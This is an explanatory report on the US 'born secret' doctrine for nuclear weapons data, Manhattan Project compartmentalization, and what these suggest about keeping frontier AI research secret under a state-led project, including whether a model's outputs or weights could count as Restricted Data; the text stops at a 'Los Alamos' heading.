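# Born-Secret Nuclear Knowledge and the Spread of AI Research

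## Two ways of handling powerful knowledge

In the United States, knowledge of how to build a nuclear weapon counts as secret from the moment it exists, no matter who thought of it or whether an official has reviewed it. Lawyers call such knowledge "born secret" and trace the rule to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Even before the law, the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, worked in secret from the start, and its managers divided the work so that few people knew all of it.

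Research on artificial intelligence (AI), by contrast, began openly. Researchers posted papers online before peer review, released code and often whole models for anyone to download, and took what they knew from one employer to the next. The field began to restrict what it shared only after the leading companies had products to protect and had started to express concern publicly about misuse.

Since 2024 several people in and around the US government have proposed that the state take a leading part in building the most advanced AI, with the Manhattan Project as the model. In this report, a "state project" means a programme of this kind, led by the government and run under state security rules. It would take over a field whose older results anyone can read. How far secrecy could still work depends a good deal on what an advanced AI system consists of and how that differs from a bomb.

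### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Today's frontier models are neural networks, which are very long calculations. The network takes in text as a row of numbers, one for each word or piece of a word (a token), and multiplies and adds them through many layers to produce a prediction. The numbers it multiplies by are the model weights. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, none of them set by hand.

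Training sets the model's weights, which start out random. The developer runs a stretch of text through the network, which predicts each next token, and a program measures how far off the predictions were. The program then works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. This repeats over trillions of tokens. The developer then trains the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks that a person or a program can score, such as mathematics problems and code. The result is a file of weights.

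Most of the expense lies in computing hardware: specialised chips, tens of thousands of them or more, in data centres that draw as much power as a town. A rule of thumb shows why. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so

operations ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens).

Training a model with 100 billion weights, well short of the largest, on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, at roughly six operations per weight per token. One chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 700 years to do this, while ten thousand such chips would need about 26 days.

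The next ingredient is data. Developers collect text from the web, books and code, remove most of the low-quality material, and add text that they have bought or that other models have generated. They also need algorithms, meaning the layout of the network and the procedure for training it. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems materially better or cheaper, and the calculation above gives an idea of its value. A technique that reaches the same result with half the operations saves this developer as much as a second set of ten thousand chips would, and its description may fit on a page. Good teams also have tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by doing that is hard to write down. For example, an experienced engineer may have a feel for whether to wait or start again when a training run goes wrong in its third week.

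A rival who starts from nothing needs all of these things, but one who gets hold of the weights needs hardly any of them. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model, which takes far fewer chips than training it did. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Some developers put the weights online themselves, and models released this way are called open-weight models.

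A developer can also get part of the benefit without the file through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that the new model acquires some of the old one's abilities. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The exact share is hard to say, and the two chairmen behind the report have reason to rate it highly because they want Chinese models out of federal systems. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* recounts their position and also reports that federal investigators had identified Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect the outputs of American systems.

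Hardware is harder to come by. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that Congress created in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China, published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on 18 November 2026. According to UA.News, in *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, the Commission found that China still struggles to produce advanced logic chips, memory chips and the equipment that makes them, and has no match for CUDA, the software with which programmers use Nvidia's chips. It put the remaining gap in computing power down mainly to US export restrictions. It also found Chinese companies using Nvidia chips remotely, through data centres in countries such as Malaysia, so a rival need not even own the hardware. None of the items on that list is an AI research result. (Chipmaking is a body of knowledge too, of course, and much of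 it is tacit.)

### What goes into a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs a design and enriched uranium or plutonium. When a neutron hits a nucleus of either material, the nucleus splits and releases energy and more neutrons. If enough material is packed closely together, each split causes more than one further split, and the reaction grows out of control in about a millionth of a second. The design has to bring the material together quickly, because a slow assembly blows itself apart before much of the material has reacted.

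Getting the material is the harder part of building a bomb. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that a bomb needs. The rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate the two by a very slight difference in mass. This process, called enrichment, takes a great deal of machinery and power. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a reactor has to make it from uranium-238, and a chemical plant then has to extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium and the Nagasaki bomb about 6 kilograms of plutonium. To get those quantities, the Manhattan Project built factories on the scale of cities, including the Y-12 uranium enrichment plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Such plants took most of the project's money, and the laboratory at Los Alamos, where physicists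 worked out the design, took a small part.

In AI, the bomb's design corresponds to algorithms, and the uranium or plutonium to chips. AI policy researchers often compare chips to fissile material. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that several treat the supply chain for advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material, the scarce physical input that a government can watch and withhold. The parallel holds fairly well for training, but it is weaker in other respects, because a chip is an ordinary commercial product and a developer can reuse it for the next model.

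A bomb programme has no equivalent of an AI model's weights. Someone who steals a bomb design still has no uranium, whereas a stolen weights file is the finished product, or very nearly, and can be copied without limit for next to nothing. An AI developer's most valuable secret is therefore the easiest to carry away, but it may also be the easiest to lock up because it is a single file.

The two technologies also differ in who is supposed to use them. According to Hatz, critics of the analogy point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. A government's bombs can serve their full purpose while sitting in bunkers. An AI company earns its money by letting millions of people query its model, and a rival could train on any of the answers. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites two analysts who find no nuclear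 counterpart to the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve. A state project could refuse to sell access, but it would have to do without the customers who now pay for much of the hardware.

### The proposals for a state project

The clearest proposal came in November 2024 in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve commissioners approved. The first of its ten key recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and acquire it. The Commission described AGI as systems that are as good as or better than humans across all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This goal is much less clear than that of the bomb-makers of 1945, because matching humans and surpassing them are different targets,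 and no single test shows when either has been reached.

Under the recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before any others.

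Both measures concern money and materials. The recommendation contains nothing about secrecy, such as classification rules, security clearances, or limits on what the contractors' researchers may publish. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. He also brought up the space race and the Apollo program, which is a very different precedent on secrecy because NASA showed astronauts on the Moon on live television.

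Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, took up the comparison in February 2025. His department runs the laboratories that descend from the Manhattan Project. After visiting Los Alamos and Sandia, he praised the project as the greatest concerted effort of science and engineering in history, in the department's statement *Secretary Wright Emphasizes Importance of AI Leadership, Nuclear Modernization* (2025). Three days later, at Oak Ridge, he called for a "Manhattan Project 2". WPLN, a Nashville public radio station, quotes him as saying that the country was at the start of this second project and had to win this race as it had won the first. His announcement that day was mainly about promoting nuclear power so that AI would have enough electricity.

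Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* reports that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, stood beside Wright, and that scientists from nine national laboratories spent the day trying out frontier models on research problems in an event with OpenAI and Anthropic. The setting hardly suggested wartime secrecy. Wright later wrote on X that "the AI race is the second Manhattan project", as The Hill reported in *Trump Energy secretary: AI race is next Manhattan Project*. He was applying the name to the whole race, including private companies, rather than to a particular government programme.

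An actual programme followed in November 2025, when President Trump launched the Genesis Mission. In the White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025), he called for a national effort to apply AI to science, "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy is to join its supercomputers, federal datasets and AI models into one platform for research on problems such as fusion and critical materials. The platform must meet classification requirements, and the energy secretary must set up vetting for everyone who seeks access. But the results he must report each year include publications. The mission is much closer to a research grant scheme than to Los Alamos. The order set no budget, as Scientific American noted at the time. By July 2026 the federal commitment had passed five billion dollars, according to Huxiu (2026), in *美国正式启动创世纪计划* ("The US formally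 launches the Genesis Mission"), and the department had chosen 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of the projects.

In October 2026 Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The Force is to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers, AI companies and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026). It has also told AI developers to report incidents, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. These announced tasks are more modest than a state project, though putting an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy looks like a step towards one. A commentator in Il Giornale's *Trump, mossa strategica* compared the appointment with Roosevelt's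 1942 decision to hand the bomb to the military.

The government has so far borrowed the Manhattan Project's name and sense of urgency, but little of its secrecy. The US government started the bomb programme and oversaw all of it. Mint's opinion piece *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls this the crucial difference between that programme and AI development. Imposing secrecy on a state AI project would be awkward because private companies already hold the knowledge, and their employees are free to resign.

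### The question in four parts

Whether the government could keep AI secret depends on what it wants to hide, from whom, for how long, and what it is willing to give up to do so. A state project might well be able to keep the weights of one model from a foreign intelligence service for a year if it were willing to cut the data centre off from the internet. The same project might well fail to keep a training technique from every other AI company for a decade while it went on hiring from those companies and selling to the public.

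The knowledge may be a model's weights, an algorithmic insight, the composition of the training data, or just the fact that something is possible. Such an existence proof helps rivals even when the method stays secret. How useful the knowledge is also depends on who the outsiders are. A government with its own chips and researchers can use a hint, while a small criminal group can do little without a finished model.

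How long a secret must last depends on the replication lag, the time between a developer's first result and a rival's matching result. If rivals would match the result on their own in six months, even perfect secrecy extends the developer's lead to six months at most. Some scholars doubt that a state project's security would achieve even that. Hatz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who has studied the bomb programme, thinks that with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would still leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

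Secrecy requires guards and sealed buildings. It also slows research because colleagues cannot read each other's work, and the developer gives up sales and loses people who leave for somewhere freer. Hatz cites the scholars Zaidi and Dafoe, who argue that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust it needs to cooperate with others.

The question is which knowledge about frontier AI a state project could keep secret, from whom, for how long, and with what drawbacks.

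## What born secret means in law

The tightest controls Congress has ever placed on information cover a single subject, nuclear energy. They date from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which transferred the bomb programme from the army to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Act also created a legal category called Restricted Data, and the born-secret doctrine applies to whatever falls within it. The phrase "born secret" does not appear in the Act. Lawyers and officials derived the doctrine from the wording of the Act's definition of Restricted Data.

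In 1946 Congress defined Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, or the use of that material to produce power. It left out whatever the AEC judged safe to publish. When Congress replaced the Act in 1954, it added weapon design by name. Restricted Data now means all data concerning:

- the design, manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons;
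- the production of special nuclear material, which means plutonium, enriched uranium and similar materials;
- the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy.

Data that fit the legal definition are Restricted Data, whether or not they are dangerous, unless the government has declassified them or removed them from the category. An engineer working in his garage who thinks up a new way to enrich uranium has produced data concerning the production of special nuclear material, and according to the doctrine his notes are Restricted Data before anyone else has read them.

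Other government information is unclassified until an official with the authority to classify it decides that it qualifies, under rules that presidents have set by executive order. Restricted Data is classified without any such decision. Quist points out in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that the Act lets officials remove information from the category but not add it.

Under the doctrine, secrecy is automatic and binds even people who have never worked for the government or seen its files. The first claim follows fairly plainly from the definition. The second is much less well founded, since it is an inference from the words "all data" and government lawyers have disagreed about it.

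### What Congress intended

Richard Hewlett, chief historian of the Department of Energy, traced the doctrine's origins in a study appended to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Senator Brien McMahon's draft of December 1945 was nearly the opposite of what the bill became. It called for "free dissemination of basic scientific information" and let the AEC restrict only related technical information, meaning processes and techniques.

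Then, in January and February 1946, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. The secretary of war, Robert Patterson, told McMahon's committee that the Espionage Act did not stop anyone from passing on military information that private persons had discovered or developed. By April the committee had given up trying to separate science from technique and adopted the category of Restricted Data instead. It renamed the section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". Many members of the House wanted still tighter control, and the bill survived one motion to send it back to committee by only nine votes.

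The senators did not expect the secrets to last. Their committee's report described the secrets as matters of science and engineering that other nations "can and will discover". It described the protection they gave as growing weaker by the day.

Whether Congress meant to bind private people is much less clear. In 1946 practically everything in the field belonged to the government project and was already classified, and the definition simply recorded that. Patterson's testimony shows that the senators had at least heard of the problem of private discoveries. But the New York City Bar Association later reviewed the reports and hearings on both Acts and found nothing about data from people with no government connection.

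In 1947 the attorney general, Tom Clark, told the AEC that there was "considerable indication" that Congress meant to cover all atomic development, inside the government or outside it. He suggested that Congress could remove any doubt by adding words such as "whatever the source or origin". The AEC passed his letter to Congress, which never added them. The question did not come up again for more than a decade, because the AEC kept nearly all work on Restricted Data under contracts and permits that imposed its security rules anyway.

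### How information leaves the category

If everything in a field starts out secret, nobody can teach it, patent it or build an industry on it until an official declassifies it. The army had published a general account of the bomb project, the Smyth Report, in August 1945, but even the basic physical properties of the heavy elements remained classified. When the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over in January 1947, it inherited hundreds of thousands of documents. Almost all of them needed review before release, and it took more than a year to release any substantial number. In August 1948 the AEC declassified work in mathematics, instruments, and physical and biological research, provided that it did not involve fission, weapons or the properties of elements above atomic number 90. Unclassified work on uranium (element 92), plutonium (element 94) or reactors was therefore still impossible.

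Companies that wanted to build power reactors found this difficult. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told Congress in 1957 that nobody outside the declassification office knew for certain what it had released, so outsiders dared publish only information they knew was out of date. Oscar Ruebhausen, who chaired a New York bar committee on atomic energy, had proposed in 1953 that atomic data should be "born free" except in categories that Congress named, such as weapons. Even the AEC's director of classification conceded that year that withholding reactor data other countries had already published was pointless.

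Congress kept the doctrine in 1954 but made information easier to release. Under the 1946 Act, the AEC could release data only if publication would not adversely affect the common defence and security, so any harm ruled out release. The 1954 Act allows release if publication would not involve "undue risk", which, as Quist explains, lets officials use more judgement. The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* still contains this test and requires continuous review of Restricted Data.

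In practice, officials declassify subjects first and documents afterwards. Eric Fygi, the Energy Department's deputy general counsel, described the procedure to Congress in 1980. A senior official, then an assistant secretary or higher, decided that a class of information no longer needed protection, and junior staff checked individual documents against that decision. New work on a declassified subject is unclassified from the start, so each declassification reduces what the born-secret rule covers.

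It is doubtful whether a release can be undone. Fygi thought it could not, because one decision could open thousands of documents and the information would soon be public. The department's 1998 rules nevertheless allow it to classify new findings in a released subject if the findings have not spread widely. Quist notes that this departs from earlier readings of the Act.

Data that mainly concern the military use of nuclear weapons can move from Restricted Data to a class called Formerly Restricted Data if the energy and defence departments agree that ordinary military secrecy will protect them. Despite the name, these data are still classified, but soldiers can see them with a military clearance instead of a special atomic one.

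### Crimes and injunctions

Possessing Restricted Data is not a crime in itself. Energy Department witnesses told the House Committee on Government Operations that private researchers who had never had access to government data did not have to submit their work for clearance either. (Inventors are a partial exception. Anyone who makes an invention useful in producing special nuclear material or atomic energy must either apply for a patent or report it to the department.)

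The crime is passing the data on, and the penalty depends on the person's state of mind. Anyone who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. The 1954 Act also allowed a death sentence if the jury recommended it. Someone without that intent who has "reason to believe" the data will be used in one of those ways faces up to ten years. In 1980, the maximum fines for these two offences were $20,000 and $10,000 respectively. Employees, contractors and others whom the government has trusted with the data commit a lesser offence merely by knowingly telling someone who is not authorised to hear it.

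The attorney general can also ask a court for an injunction if the energy secretary judges that someone is about to break the Act. An injunction against a publisher is a prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before it is published. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart would have allowed an injunction only where publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people. Justice White gave weight to the fact that Congress had passed no law authorising an injunction in such cases. For nuclear weapons data, the government could claim that the Act provides that authority.

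### A student's bomb

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a physics student at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. He called himself a below-average student and argued that if he could do it, almost any intelligent person could, so the government ought to guard plutonium more closely. Zhang and Henderson write in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

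His paper easily fits the definition, because it is data concerning the design of an atomic weapon. If the doctrine is right, the paper was Restricted Data as soon as he wrote it, and the government did not need to classify it.

It is less clear whether Phillips would have committed a crime by handing out copies. He had no wish to injure anyone, so a prosecutor would have had to show that he had reason to believe a reader would use the design against the United States or to benefit a foreign nation. That would have been difficult if he gave it to his professor, but much easier if he gave it to a foreign embassy. Quist lists the main disputes over privately generated data and counts only one, not this one, in which the government went to court against someone who refused to comply. The Phillips case is good evidence of what the government was prepared to claim, but no judge ruled on whether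 the claim was sound.

### Centrifuges and lasers

By then, the government's lawyers had spent years arguing about whether the Act covers private work. In 1960 several American companies wanted to develop the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates uranium-235 from the slightly heavier uranium-238. If it worked well, a country could enrich uranium cheaply in plants small enough to hide. The AEC could not easily refuse, because private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent research and a ban would have left the American companies behind.

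The Atomic Energy Commission first considered offering permits that would give companies access to government data if they accepted government security rules. But a company that wanted no government data would have had no reason to sign, so in April 1961 the commission applied the permit rules to those companies as well, without explaining what gave it the authority to do so.

In a 1964 draft regulation known as Part 26, the AEC's staff finally stated their theory that the definition covered information from anyone, including people who had never taken part in the government's atomic work. Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, argued against this in 1965. Controlling private people's information would have been a drastic step, he said, and Congress would have mentioned it if it had intended this. The Act gave the AEC power to protect data that people received during authorised activities,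 and it required security promises from contractors and licensees. Barrett inferred that the AEC had no such power over anyone else.

Franklin Parks, the AEC's legal expert on the permit rules, admitted that there was "substantial merit" in Barrett's argument, but replied that Barrett had ignored the history. Protecting the secret of the bomb had been the overriding concern in 1946, he argued, and one had to read the Act as a whole in that light. Hewlett observes that Parks never quite answered Barrett's points about the text. The Justice Department eventually accepted a version that did not mention criminal penalties.

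The AEC published this version for comment in 1967. The New York City Bar Association called the definition "fragile support" for such a large limit on private rights, and thought the rule would violate the constitutional guarantees of free speech and due process. The staff tried sharper definitions to meet the complaint that the rule was vague, but colleagues objected that the new wording left loopholes. After two more revisions the commissioners were still unconvinced. In 1969 they sent the legal questions out for further study, and the regulation never took effect.

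The AEC mostly got its way regardless. Quist reports that in the second half of the 1960s the AEC asked four companies with permits to stop their centrifuge research, and they did. Late in 1969 KMS Industries, a research firm in Michigan, consulted the AEC about using lasers to heat pellets of thermonuclear fuel until they fused, which had possible uses in hydrogen bomb design. For cases like this the AEC returned to a type of contract from the 1950s that involved no money but bound the company to the AEC's secrecy rules, whether or not the born-secret doctrine was valid.

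Under the 1998 rules, only the energy secretary or the deputy secretary can determine that privately generated information is Restricted Data, and they must do so personally and in writing. The secretary first used this power in June 2001, for parts of a laser enrichment process called SILEX. This requirement fits poorly with the born-secret doctrine, under which information is secret without any official deciding that it is. But it is only a departmental rule, and the Act's definition of Restricted Data is unchanged.

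Enrichment is certainly within the Act's subject matter, and the government has claimed authority over private work on it since the 1960s. A company working on enrichment can expect that claim to hold in practice, but it is less secure in law because the companies gave way and no court had to choose between Barrett and Parks.

### *The Progressive* and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-leaning monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, refused to give way to the government over an article on government secrecy. It had commissioned the piece from Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former air force captain who had taken a few undergraduate science courses. According to *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), Morland spent six months reading, interviewing Energy Department officials, and visiting weapons plants and museums. He used what he learned to work out how a hydrogen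 bomb operates. The government never alleged that he had seen classified papers.

Four Argonne National Laboratory employees, who also wrote *Born Secret*, had read a draft for the magazine. They found serious technical errors and none of the sizes, proportions or precise shapes that a designer would need. They thought only a large nation with advanced technology could use it, and only after spending billions of dollars. One of them, George Stanford, still feared that the article would make the bomb seem less mysterious and prompt somebody to start work on one.

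Another reader passed a draft to the Energy Department, and the editors sent their own copy for officials to check the facts. The department replied that parts of the draft were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused. A federal court issued a temporary order on 9 March, and on 26 March Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction.

Much of the argument was about whether public facts can become secret when combined. The government conceded that some of Morland's material was already public, but maintained that it could still classify public information that became dangerous once "drawn together, synthesized and collated". It added that Morland's original ideas were Restricted Data too, because Congress had meant such information to be classified at birth.

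This reasoning has some merit, because picking the right facts out of thousands takes skill, and a complete design saves a weapons programme more time than its scattered parts. But under such a rule a writer cannot stay within the law by sticking to published sources, because the combination may itself be secret. The magazine argued that the statute was unconstitutionally vague, since no citizen could tell what was Restricted Data and what the government had released. It also cited a 1945 decision in which an appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of a man who had gathered facts about American aircraft production from magazines, catalogues and conversations and sent them to Germany.

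Warren sided with the government. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and build a bomb sooner. He also saw concepts in the article that he could not find in any public source, so he did not have to decide whether a secret can consist of public facts alone. He held that "communicates" in the Act includes publishing in a magazine, and that the Act was neither vague nor too broad.

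The Supreme Court had suggested in 1931 that the government could stop a newspaper from printing troop movements in wartime, and Warren considered the article comparable. He reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine might kill enormous numbers of people, and he put the right to live above the freedom of the press. The comparison with troop movements is the weakest part of his reasoning. An enemy can sink a troopship the day after reading about it, but a country that learns a principle of bomb design still needs years of work to build a weapon, so it is hard to see how the harm is immediate.

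No higher court settled the matter. That August, Charles Hansen, a California programmer, sent newspapers and members of Congress a letter containing substantially the same information. The government obtained an order against a student paper in Berkeley on 15 September. The next day *The Madison Press Connection*, which was not among the letter's known recipients, printed the letter. The government dropped its case on 17 September, four days after the appeals court heard arguments.

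One trial judge applied the doctrine to Morland's article without discussing it by name, and his ruling delayed publication for about six months. The ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts. The lawsuit also caused some of the harm it was meant to prevent, because the defence secretary, Harold Brown, stated in a public affidavit that the article correctly described the basic principles of the weapon.

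The Energy Department told the House Committee on Government Operations that the Act had served it well. Representative Paul McCloskey asked Fygi whether the threat of using the law, more than the law itself, was the department's key weapon. Fygi answered that this "may very well be true".

### A language model that works it out

The Atomic Energy Act does not cover AI research as such, but a language model might produce nuclear weapons data. Zhang and Henderson, both at Princeton, argue that the Act could apply to a model that puts together a weapon design from public text, as Phillips and Morland did. The output would be data concerning weapon design, and because the doctrine applies regardless of the data's origin, it would be Restricted Data even though no person had thought of it.

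Zhang and Henderson distinguish between models by how the developer releases them. If the developer keeps the weights and can filter what users see, perhaps only the outputs are born secret. With an open-weight model, outsiders can get round almost any filter, so the weights themselves might be Restricted Data from the moment training puts the information in them. They suggest that this could apply only to the weights that hold the nuclear information. This would be hard to put into practice, because a network spreads what it has learned across a great many weights, and developers have no dependable way to remove a single topic.

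A prosecutor would still need to show the developer's state of mind. In the *Progressive* case, as Zhang and Henderson read it, Warren more or less took "reason to believe" for granted once he had found the information dangerous. AI companies have made state of mind easier to show by publishing warnings about their own products. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that frontier models were getting substantially closer to posing real risks in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. A defence lawyer would answer that a general warning about future models does not give a developer reason to believe that a particular answer will be used to injure the United States. That defence is weaker for open weights, because a developer who posts them publicly knows that foreign governments can download them.

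Zhang and Henderson seem too confident in seeing a "high chance" of liability even where a model draws only on public sources. A court would have to accept that the Act binds private people and that public facts can combine into a secret, both of which the *Progressive* case left open. It would then have to hold that a company communicated a text that none of its employees had read. An injunction against releasing a model's weights looks more plausible than a conviction, because the government would be asking a judge to prevent irreversible harm, and the risk of such harm is what persuaded Warren.

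Developers also cannot easily find out how the law applies to their models. Only someone with the right clearance can tell whether a model's bomb design is correct, and telling the developer that it is would confirm a secret, much as Brown's affidavit did. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and a regular procedure for testing models, so that smaller developers need not rely on private conversations with officials. They also wonder whether controlling information is still the right tool if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that the government may do better to intervene further downstream.

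## Compartmentalization in the Manhattan Project

The secrecy that Congress wrote into law in 1946 began before the army's bomb project. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in 1939, later said that physicists, rather than generals or security officers, had started it, and that the Hungarian refugee Leo Szilard was mostly responsible. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of whether the US government could lawfully classify AI research, quotes the remark.

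### The physicists' own censorship

Szilard had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that researchers share dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien and thought his chain reaction unworkable, as it was in the form he then had in mind.

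In January 1939 news reached New York that neutrons could split uranium nuclei. Nobody yet knew whether each split released enough new neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. Szilard asked Fermi to keep his work on the question secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a chain reaction he considered unlikely and Szilard by assuming it would happen.

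By mid-March the Columbia physicists had measured about two neutrons per fission, and German troops had occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and his friends proposed a pact. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Fermi reluctantly went along with the majority at Columbia, and two prominent British physicists promised their support.

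Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, which had just published its own finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons, refused to withhold further results. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and he expected somebody else to publish if he did not. His team would then lose the credit and perhaps the money for its work on nuclear power. A misleading American news release had also persuaded him that the secret was already out. In April his group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split (the true figure is about 2.5), and scientists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments.

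A single refusal was enough to end the pact. Joliot's reasons for refusing were sensible, given that he had heard about it only from two refugees loosely attached to the Columbia group.

Szilard continued on his own, withholding a paper on reactor design in February 1940. That spring he got others to hold back their work, including Columbia's graphite measurements and a prediction by Louis Turner of Princeton that reactors could make the element later named plutonium. The government already had a uranium committee, but it would do nothing about secrecy. An admiral who sat in on one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

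In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee that he chaired. The committee released the harmless papers and circulated the others to a limited number of researchers, and Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within a few weeks the system covered all American fission research. But self-censorship works only if authors recognise what is dangerous, and that June two Berkeley physicists had published a letter in *Physical Review* describing the first step towards plutonium because they had not seen that it had anything to do with fission.

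Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because a few editors handled nearly all important American physics papers, and partly because France had fallen. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

### Groves's rule

In the same month, fission research came under the National Defense Research Committee, a government body run largely by civilian scientists. The committee compartmentalized the work, telling each person only the classified information his task required. Quist suspects that the scientists did this to convince the army and navy that academics could keep secrets. The committee's secretary later thought such rigid division had been unnecessary.

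The army took over the bomb project in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge that September. Groves, an engineer, said later that he had never dealt with security before. He inherited compartmentalization and made it much stricter. In his memoir he called it "the very heart of security". Each man was to know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* quotes this passage and describes how the army put the rule into practice. A general or a member of Congress had no right to information merely because of his position.

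In the factories, engineers divided up the blueprints so that each person's share revealed as little as possible about the whole. Equipment orders required suppliers to make and assemble each item in different places. Plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Employees worked in small teams and were not allowed to inspect or discuss other teams' work, and most did not know what their plant made. At the Y-12 uranium plant, managers gave workers a plausible but false account of the process and the product. This secrecy was workable because a person can watch a dial and turn a knob without knowing what the machine is for.

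Scientists at different laboratories needed written agreements before they could exchange results. In June 1943 Groves drew one up with Arthur Compton, whose Chicago laboratory worked on reactors and plutonium, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The two laboratories could share only data that would help the work at both. The agreement excluded information on production reactors, weapons and timetables, and it named the people who could talk. Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago to discuss the most sensitive matters in person. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without permission from Groves, the only person who knew about the entire project.

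### Outsiders, insiders and clearances

It is easy to confuse compartmentalization with two other practices, keeping outsiders from learning about the project and deciding which people to trust.

Groves used fences, passes, code names and censorship to keep the project secret from outsiders. Los Alamos was "Site Y" and plutonium was "94" in letters and documents. Censors read the mail at Los Alamos, and security staff checked some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for leaks. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium or a list of other elements. Compliance was voluntary, and most of them complied. Papers near the plants in Tennessee and Washington State could still print some local news, since complete silence about thousands of newcomers would have attracted more attention. Even so, Oppenheimer told the Senate in 1945 that a year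 earlier every physicist in the country had known what Los Alamos was doing, because so many of their colleagues had gone to one remote place.

A clearance is an official's judgement about whether to let a person in, based on an investigation of his past and associates. Oppenheimer had given money to Communist causes, and his wife and brother had been party members. In June 1943, an army counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the party and proposed replacing him as one option. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance the next month because he considered him "absolutely essential to the project". He weighed the risk against Oppenheimer's usefulness, as he did with other scientists in short supply.

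Passing such a check does not entitle anyone to the secrets. Schneier (2013) explains in *Protecting Against Leakers* that the military tells even people with the right clearance only what they need to know.

These practices guard against different failures. Clearance checks are meant to keep out spies, whom censorship can't stop once they are on the payroll. Compartmentalization limits what a spy on the inside can take, unless his job requires the secret itself. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who passed bomb data from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, had such a job. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) takes its count of leak investigations from the project's official history, and in most cases the investigators found carelessness or ignorance.

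### Los Alamos

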